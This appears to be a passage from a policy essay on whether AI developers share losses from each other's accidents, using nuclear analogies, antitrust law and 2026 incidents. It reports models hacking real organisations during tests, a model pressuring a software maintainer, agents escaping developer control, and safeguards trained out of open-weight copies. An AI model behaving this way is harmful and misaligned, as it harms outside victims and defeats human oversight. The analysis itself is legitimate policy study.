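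Finally, rivals gain from an accident only if customers stay in the market. Contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of companies with no contamination, because shoppers could easily eat something else. After a crash, someone who has to cross an ocean will probably choose another airline. After an AI accident, many businesses could still return to older software or give the work back to their staff, which would hurt every developer. As they come to depend on AI, they will be more likely to switch to another developer instead. Growing dependence on AI could therefore make developers less like hostages and more like rivals, unless an accident is so bad that a government takes the choice away from customers.

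## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to other developers

In 2026, models from several leading AI developers broke into other organisations' computers during testing. The incidents caused little direct damage and no mass casualties, so they are only a weak test of whether one developer's accident hurts the others. They are still the closest thing to a test so far, because regulators, courts, investors and voters have had time to react.

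### The incidents and their direct victims

The largest incident came in July, when about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability and had disabled certain safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The report describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the service it provides.

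In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was examining Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute wrote in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. Anthropic still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. The institute also had something to explain, because it had run the test with internet access switched on.

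Google's incidents happened before the other developers' but were the last to become public. On September 18 the company confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that an outside firm called Irregular was running the test and had asked Gemini to attack a fictional company, which had the same name as a real one. Irregular had also left internet access on by mistake. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted those affected and worked with the testing firm on changes to its procedures. Google learned of the break-ins in late July but did not think it had to make them public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*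 (2026).

In all these cases, the direct victims were outsiders with no part in the tests. Any harm to rival developers had to come later, through how other people reacted.

### A shared cause

Irregular had also run tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into real systems. It told Sabin that the same security problems had led to those incidents and to Gemini's. A person familiar with the matter said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Until Google confirmed its break-ins, it was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed any.

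One supplier's mistakes contributed to incidents at several firms, so the run of incidents resembles contagion even though these firms had incidents of their own. Suppose a developer ends up 5 units worse off after such a run. If its own incident did 3 units of harm, its rivals' incidents did the other 2, and it was their hostage. If its own incident did 6 units of harm, its rivals' incidents left it 1 unit better off. Outsiders can observe at most the total of 5, so they can't tell which happened. A clean test would need a frontier developer with no incident of its own, and few were left by late September.

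A common supplier gives developers a reason to cooperate even if they profit from each other's accidents. Gemini broke into the three companies in May, but Irregular says it notified the developers only in late July. A developer that spotted such a fault early and warned the others would help its competitors, but it could expect similar warnings in return. The nuclear industry missed such an opportunity in 1977, when nobody effectively warned other reactor owners about the near-accident at Davis-Besse.

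### Legal action against OpenAI alone

The states have aimed their legal response to the Hugging Face attack at the company responsible, OpenAI. In a letter described in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe.

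If OpenAI alone had to stop these tests, its rivals could continue with theirs and might release their next models sooner. The NRC's licensing pause in 1979, by contrast, held up every utility that was waiting for a licence.

California went further on November 16, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The accusation of concealment may help OpenAI's rivals, much as a similar accusation against Cruise probably helped Waymo.

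The fines could be trivial or enormous. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation linked to it. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the judge instead counted every person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the company to hand over any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. None of this would directly cost Anthropic or Google anything.

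OpenAI's defence could still draw in other developers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major developer had identified. A company under attack benefits from persuading people that its competitors have the same problem, while those competitors want people to believe they don't. If OpenAI makes this argument in court, it may have to point to other developers' incidents.

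Bonta's legal theory could also affect other developers. He argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. If California's appeal courts accepted that careless testing of AI agents can be a public nuisance, the state could use the same argument against any other developer that tests agents there. The case is only a few weeks old, so this risk to OpenAI's rivals is still hypothetical.

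At least eight other states are also suing OpenAI, but over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. Florida filed the first of these suits in June, before the Hugging Face attack in July (Florida Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These suits are evidence that states are willing to pursue one developer at a time, but not that the attack caused more lawsuits.

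### Federal action that reached other developers

The federal government has taken a broader approach. The table lists the main official responses, along with one proposal in Congress:

| Response | What led to it | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| California's lawsuit | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Other states' lawsuits | ChatGPT's alleged effects on its users | OpenAI |
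| Federal duty to report incidents | Anthropic's use of government systems | All AI companies |
| Federal demands for documents | Safety incidents at several developers | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Federal demands for testimony | The same investigation | Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies |
| Bill against superintelligence | No single incident | Anyone building it |

The duty to report incidents is the clearest case of one developer's accident burdening the others. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 in August and one in May. The department said it had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised its systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The next day, a White House task force called the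 Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. This was the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

So far the new duty looks light. The task force called it a national security obligation but did not specify penalties or say how it would enforce the rule. A careful developer would want to investigate and fix its incidents anyway, so the main added burden is telling the government about them quickly. In 1979, by contrast, utility executives were speculating about billions of dollars in new safety equipment.

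The visa forms did much less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but they led directly to a rule for all developers, while the attack led mostly to action against OpenAI. The response may have been broader this time because the government itself was affected, or because the task force was new in October and wanted to act. Officials may also have been reacting to the whole series of incidents, with Anthropic's disclosure finally prompting them to act. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe the rule as part of a more active stance by the administration. On any of these explanations, how far the damage spread to other developers depended as much on officials' choices as on what the model had done.

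The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating more than one developer. On October 14 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

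The investigation is weaker evidence of contagion than it first appears, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both had incidents of their own. The choice of companies also doesn't match the list of incidents very well. Google's and Meta's models had broken into real systems too, but by late October only OpenAI and Anthropic had received demands for documents, although the FTC planned to send more. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, some of its trouble comes from its poor relations with the administration, and it might have faced an investigation even without the attack on Hugging Face.

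A law against building superintelligence would do far more damage to the industry than either of these measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would imprison anyone who built it, according to Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out*. Even if all 95 House Democrats in the group Casar leads voted for the bill, it would have fewer than half of the 218 votes it needs when every member is present. Sanders had called for a pause before he introduced the bill, so the summer's incidents probably strengthened an existing campaign.

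### Ten days in September

The incidents became public in quick succession, alongside warnings from the developers' own staff. *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, a Reuters report (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), traces the sequence from September 3, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and admitted that it was finding its models harder to control and monitor. On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Amodei called for slower development on September 12, and the heads of several rival companies soon joined him. On September 16 OpenAI and Anthropic revealed six more incidents, after reporters had found that their models' unauthorised activity went further than the companies had said. Google's confirmation followed two days later.

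Once one developer had admitted to break-ins, reporters had good reason to ask the others whether they had any. Those questions could hurt only rivals with something to disclose. Google had known about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks before it confirmed them. A developer with a clean record would have lost nothing and might have won customers by answering. This pressure encourages a firm to prevent its own accidents, or to hide them better, more than to prevent accidents at other firms.

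The warnings from staff, by contrast, were about the whole industry from the start. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

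The summer's accidents probably contributed to Coxon's much larger audience, but Lichtenberg points out that people had already turned against the industry over data centres. Three organisations that track opinion found that it shifted from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first three months of the year, before the attack on Hugging Face, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

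By September, 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity bills. In two other polls, at least 71 percent opposed a data centre in their own area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. These are opinions about data centres and electricity prices, so they are poor evidence of how the incidents affected people's view of AI itself. It would be a similar mistake to blame Three Mile Island for the collapse in reactor orders, which happened before the accident.

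Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more believable when they hear it often, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often too. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and something as arbitrary as the timing of an early post can start it. If this is what happened in September, the damage to the industry depended partly on luck, and a similar accident in another month might have passed with little notice.

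Politicians reacted quickly but disagreed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China. Bensinger and Seetharaman note that Congress had made little progress on bills to regulate AI. An accident can hurt every developer through politics only if politicians agree to act, and in September the president opposed acting.

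### Customers and investors

Investors showed little sign of expecting the incidents to ruin the industry. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and its figures imply about $850 billion for OpenAI. In mid-September, after most of the disclosures, Reuters reported that the two companies could each be worth well over $1 trillion when they went public. Anthropic filed publicly to do so on October 26, the day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives.

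These valuations rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. AI models improved a great deal between June and September, which would have raised the companies' expected value. If the incidents lowered Anthropic's value by 5 percent but better models raised it by 20 percent, an observer would see only a net increase. Estimates of a company's price in a share sale also tend to come from people who hope the sale will go well.

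An event study like those that followed Three Mile Island would run into several problems. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer, so there was no daily price to follow. Google's parent company and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from other things. Suppose the part of such a company's daily return that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent. Over five trading days, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

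1.5 × √5 ≈ 3.4 percent

so a loss would have to reach about 6.6 percent before a researcher could confidently tell it from chance. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion, far more than three small break-ins could plausibly cost it.

The events also came very close together. Coxon resigned within five trading days of the launch of Astra, and the first trading day after Amodei's essay was within five of Coxon's resignation. The five trading days after the essay included both the six new incidents and Google's confirmation. A researcher could measure how the whole fortnight affected AI shares, but could hardly separate the effect of one developer's accident from that of another's or from the warnings. The public also learned of most of these incidents long after they happened, so investors were reacting to the disclosures rather than the accidents.

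The number of customers who switched between developers would be more useful, because it measures the gain to rivals directly. Even a little switching could outweigh the contagion seen so far. PitchBook put Anthropic's recurring revenue at $47 billion a year in June, with 80 percent of it, or about $38 billion, coming from businesses. Suppose another developer's accident had led to the duty to report incidents, and complying cost Anthropic $20 million a year. If half of any new revenue were profit, Anthropic could cover that cost with $40 million of extra sales, about a tenth of one percent of what businesses already pay it. The compliance cost and profit margin are invented, but the duty would have to cost far more to matter more than a small movement of customers.

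Business ties between developers could make one company's accident hurt another. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors it gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers and sales channels, and named SpaceX and Microsoft among those customers. Microsoft develops AI models, and Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and the developer xAI. If one of these companies had a serious accident and cut its spending, Anthropic would lose revenue from a major customer, even though it might also gain from a competitor's setback. American nuclear utilities in 1979 did not depend on one another for sales.

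### What the three positions can claim

The speed of the federal response in October gives some support to the view that developers are already mutual hostages. Anthropic disclosed a nearly harmless incident involving 20 visa applications, and within a day every AI company in the country had a new obligation. It is reasonable to infer that a disaster would bring something much worse, but this assumes that governments respond more strongly to more serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, and no comparable rule followed it directly. A worse accident might also make the guilty company easier to identify and punish.

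The better evidence for seeing developers primarily as rivals is how little developers other than OpenAI lost. Only OpenAI faces California's lawsuit over Hugging Face, and the one new rule that clearly spread from one firm to all the others looks inexpensive to comply with. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, was still on course for one of the largest share sales in history. But the rivalry view also predicts that customers and staff will leave a developer after an accident, and neither the lawsuits nor the valuations show whether many left OpenAI. Most customers may have seen no reason to move because the other developers had similar incidents.

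The pattern of responses best fits the view that law creates shared exposure. The attorneys general used laws that apply to one company's conduct, so only that company faced consequences. The White House task force could have told Anthropic alone to report its incidents, but it wrote its rule for the whole industry, which spread the consequences to other developers. However, nobody had to pass a liability law or set up a compulsory insurer beforehand. Officials extended the consequences to every developer after the accident, in a single day, as the mutual-hostage view implies they would.

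Whether this makes developers behave like hostages depends on what they expect next time. In the earlier example of developers as rivals, each one gained 10 on balance from a competitor's accident. In the example of developers as hostages, each one lost 40. Suppose the first result follows when officials punish only the firm responsible and the second when they restrict everyone. If p is the chance that they restrict everyone, a rival expects to lose on balance when

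40p > 10(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 20 percent. After October, a developer could easily believe that the chance of an industry-wide response is higher than that. But the rule that officials imposed in October costs nothing like 40. If p were 50 percent, an industry-wide response would have to leave each rival more than 10 worse off before the rival had a selfish reason to help prevent the accident. A short pause in training might cost that much, but a duty to report incidents almost certainly does not.

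## Developers in China and others outside a shared body

Any body through which AI developers police one another will leave some developers out. Accidents at those developers can still hurt the members, and outsiders may be able to take members' customers because they don't have to follow the body's rules. INPO had neither problem among American nuclear utilities, because they all belonged to it and did not compete for customers.

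The accidents of outsiders do less to undermine a shared body than one might expect. Take six developers, four of them members. Each has a 2 percent chance a year of an accident that costs every other firm 40, and inspections halve that chance for members. A member's expected yearly loss from other firms' accidents then falls from

5 × 0.02 × 40 = 4.0

to

3 × 0.01 × 40 + 2 × 0.02 × 40 = 2.8

The two outsiders cause more than half of the remaining losses, but inspections are just as worthwhile, because the member saves 1.2 with or without outsiders. This changes if an accident would end the whole industry, because that can happen only once. If outsiders had a 50 percent chance of causing a permanent ban anyway, the members' precautions would be worth half as much.

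Losing customers is a more direct threat. In the earlier example of a safeguard that was too expensive for one firm alone, each of four developers gained 0.7 if all adopted it. If the safeguard also made their products slower or more expensive, and an outsider took business worth 1 from each developer, each would be 0.3 worse off and would do better to abandon the agreement.

### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

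The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI has to INPO. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the news items in its *Publications* mention no new member since then.

Elon Musk's xAI is not a member of the Forum. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that it was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, which is true only if one leaves out Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI are not members, and neither is Mistral, the best-known French developer.

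Some of these firms could probably meet the Frontier Model Forum's technical requirement for membership. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer less than a year behind the leaders can qualify. The other conditions are harder to meet. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, show that its safety reviews can delay a release, support outside evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

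INPO admits good and bad operators alike and spends much of its effort on the bad ones. A body that instead requires a good safety record for membership can vouch for its members, but it excludes the careless firms that could most easily ruin them.

xAI has joined a looser arrangement. In September 2026 it signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories promised independent audits and controls to stop their models from hacking. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and "morally binding" was President Trump's description. Still, Musk has also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown and Hassabis's plan for a FINRA-like body, so xAI's absence from the Forum is weak evidence that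 it would refuse binding rules.

A third, narrower grouping consists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI said on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards.

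Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government involved in the AI safety organization they are founding. According to 李's Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House's draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. They have not settled who can join, and they do not expect their first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many makers of open-source models.

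| | Frontier Model Forum | White House commitment | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Members | Signed | Founders |
| Meta | Member | Signed | Not expected in the first evaluations |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Members | Did not sign | Not founders |
| xAI, Nvidia | Not members | Signed | Not founders |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI | Not members | Did not sign | Not founders |

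Some people in the industry told 李's sources that the new authority could become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers could be shut out of writing the standards that would later apply to them. That would give outsiders a reason to distrust the authority even if they feared a shared disaster.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, use or change these open-weight models. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that these developers also charge far less than their foreign competitors. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, 22 releases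 from five Chinese developers placed above the best American open model on one popular ranking in 2025, and Mistral made the only non-Chinese open model in the top 25.

Publishing a model's weights limits what any inspector can do. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own computers, it can switch the model off, but Moonshot cannot switch off a model that thousands of people have copied, some of whom may have trained the safeguards out of it. If Moonshot joined a shared body, the body could influence its next model but could do nothing about the copies already in circulation. The body would therefore have to settle every safety question before a model's release. The same would apply to an American member that published its weights.

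An attacker could use such a model to exploit security flaws in software. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, Z.AI's GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

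### How far behind the outsiders are

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on the tests used. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports the same figure from Mozilla. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

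*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between Chinese and US AI at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. This figure is hard to compare with the others, since closing the last few points on a test can take months.

Hacking ability matters more here than general ability, because most of the accidents of 2026 involved hacking. When Moonshot presented its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, analysts said it could narrow the gap with American models within "weeks", as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) described tests by the British and American governments in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. By mid-October,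 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking.

That lag offers little protection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, they will match those agents at hacking in about January or February 2027, or perhaps later if the agents were more capable than the models then on sale. Whoever runs the open-weight models will be able to do so without OpenAI's permission or safeguards. The lag also limits how long members can hold back together, since two three-month delays would use it up.

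The gap may now be growing. In November the American government restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres that use advanced chips. OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile tightened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures have delayed releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months.

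Chinese developers were already short of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as China's MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

If the restrictions hold, outsiders will take less business from American developers and will reach dangerous abilities later. But the restrictions also make it harder to build a shared body that includes China. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on "adversarial distillation" in February, so its members are working together, among other things, to keep competitors from copying their models. A Chinese developer that had just lost its chips and its access to American models would have good reason to see an American-led inspectorate as another way to slow it down.

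### Chernobyl and the World Association of Nuclear Operators

Nuclear operators have also faced a dangerous outsider. Western utilities had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors, but the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 still hurt them. Aktar found that American utilities lost a little of their share value. In Italy, voters turned against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and by 1990 the country had closed all its reactors.

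In May 1989, companies and state enterprises from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a nongovernmental body, in Moscow. Almost every operator of a commercial nuclear plant now belongs, including those in Russia and China. Members agree to report incidents to one another and to let teams of engineers from other operators review their plants. Since Fukushima, they have agreed to a review at least once every four years.

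WANO can tell a member what is wrong with its plant and press it to act, but it cannot fine the member, take away its licence or close a reactor. It keeps its reviews confidential, so the public cannot add to the pressure. INPO has no such powers either, but it can rely on the NRC and on an insurer that requires membership. WANO instead deals with dozens of governments, some much stricter than others. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when the plant melted down in 2011.

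Even so, WANO shows that operators will open their plants to foreigners they have no power over, even across a deep political divide. It helped that they did not compete for customers and had few commercial secrets to protect from one another. This still seems to be true, as Camacho reports that INPO, which shares operating data through WANO, has helped to bring a next-generation reactor into service in China. American AI developers, by contrast, are spending money to limit what Chinese developers learn from them.

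### Nuclear newcomers outside INPO

Even a body that once included every company in an industry can stop covering the whole industry when new firms enter. Dozens of companies now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, and most have never built one before. Camacho found that of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for such reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The reactor companies Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy told Camacho they might join INPO's programmes but made no commitment. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet explained how it would oversee very small reactors.

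Newcomers therefore do not seem to feel like hostages, even in the nuclear industry, where the idea began. An established utility could lose billions of dollars in running plants if another company's reactor melts down, but a start-up with only a design on paper has little to lose yet and might run out of money long before anyone's accident could ruin it. The danger is mainly that a start-up's accident would harm the established utilities. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if it does not come together.

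The newcomers are probably less indifferent than the count of one in nine suggests. INPO's supplier programme already has eleven reactor companies, including start-ups outside the pilot, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Oklo, a pilot company backed by Sam Altman, hopes to join as early as this year. Most of the start-ups also have no plant to insure, so the insurer's rule gives them no reason to join yet.

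INPO can benefit even a firm that cares nothing for the industry's reputation. A 1998 MIT study found that its work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. Place puts the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so a plant that avoids one every year or two has a good reason to stay in INPO. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks newcomers see mostly red tape because they have not yet had these benefits. An AI body might attract outsiders in the same way, for instance by warning them of flaws that would let thieves steal their models. But open-weight developers give their models away, so this service would help them little.

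### Whether a Chinese accident would hurt American developers

If a Chinese model caused a serious accident in the United States, American politicians could do little to punish its developer. The easiest response would be to ban Chinese models, which would send their American customers to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The accident would also strengthen the argument that America has to stay ahead, and so weaken the case for a pause.

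But a ban would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. To control those, the government might restrict who can run any powerful model, or require companies that rent out computing power to check what their customers do with it. These rules would also bind American developers. If the Chinese developer had distilled its model from an American one, people might also ask whether the original was any safer.

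Using the earlier figures for the 2026 incidents, a developer expects to lose on balance from another developer's accident if the chance of an industry-wide response is above 20 percent. That chance is probably lower when the accident is foreign, because politicians can blame someone else. Similarly, Chernobyl did only modest harm to most American utilities. A moderate Chinese accident would therefore probably help American developers. One that killed thousands of people could hurt them badly, because it would make voters afraid of AI in general.

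An accident at an American developer would more clearly help Chinese ones. If Washington responded by pausing American development, Chinese developers would gain time to catch up. If the US government withdrew an American model, companies abroad that depended on it would look for one that no government could switch off, such as a downloaded copy of Qwen or Kimi. But a pause would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to distil, and Beijing might tighten its own rules for fear of a similar accident at home.

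American developers probably stand to lose more from each other's accidents than from Chinese ones, and Chinese developers may gain from American accidents. That is a poor basis for the two groups to police each other, at least for accidents short of the very worst.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have other reasons to cooperate because they have to worry about the victims as well as the companies. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

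Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the meeting differently. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

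The incident channel is the most useful of these for the developers. It could do one part of WANO's work by passing on warnings about faults that models in both countries might share. But it connects governments, so a company has to tell its own government before a warning can reach the other country. American developers have been required to report some incidents since October.

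## What antitrust law lets developers agree on

Developers that want to police one another must comply with American antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. The nuclear utilities hardly competed, so these limits mattered little to them. AI developers compete for the same customers, four of whom sued them in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### Outright bans and the rule of reason

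Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts treat only unreasonable restraints as illegal, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements are so likely to hurt customers that courts treat them as illegal "per se", which means they won't consider any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If OpenAI and Google agreed to charge at least $30 a month for their chatbots, they would lose in court even if they could prove that $30 was a fair price.

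Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. If the same two companies jointly designed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, a judge would ask whether the project made their products better or gave them a way to weaken rivals.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a model, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not violate it. But the federal government, state attorneys general and private customers can sue over an agreement, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

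### Whether safety is a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ethical ban on competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work that was "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) notes that the Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and a court could not decide otherwise for one industry.

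If developers agreed to delay their models because competition was making AI unsafe, their defence would be nearly the same. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat them more leniently, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't the companies' customers. But a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the difference between the two cases is smaller than it seems.

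A second case leaves developers slightly more room. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily ban agreements to limit output. But because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, the Court applied the rule of reason to the college sports association's limit on televised football games, and still ruled against the association.

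Developers could try to argue that they are in a similar position. If one firm's accident could lead to a ban on advanced AI, a joint delay that prevents the accident might give customers more AI in the long run. The rule of reason allows this argument because it is about output rather than the danger of competition. The argument depends on developers being mutual hostages, so a judge would have to decide whether they are.

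It would be hard to prove. Suppose a three-month pause lowered the chance of a ten-year ban by one percentage point. Customers would lose three months of progress to save an expected

0.01 × 120 months = 1.2 months

Customers would benefit overall only if the pause lowered the chance of a ban by more than 2.5 percentage points, and nobody can measure such a chance that precisely.

### From shared warnings to shared delays

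Sharing information about threats carries the least antitrust risk. A warning that thieves are using a certain trick to steal models doesn't limit what anyone sells. But competitors can misuse regular contact to discuss prices or release dates, and this is easier when there are few of them.

American companies could fight distillation better if they told each other which accounts and networks the copying came from, but they have been cautious even about discussing it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that its members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed countering it at all. Meserole's organisation would gain from looser rules, but he is unlikely to have invented this difference. Identifying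 an attacker only requires sharing facts, whereas a joint response might require competitors to agree to refuse the same customers or delay releases.

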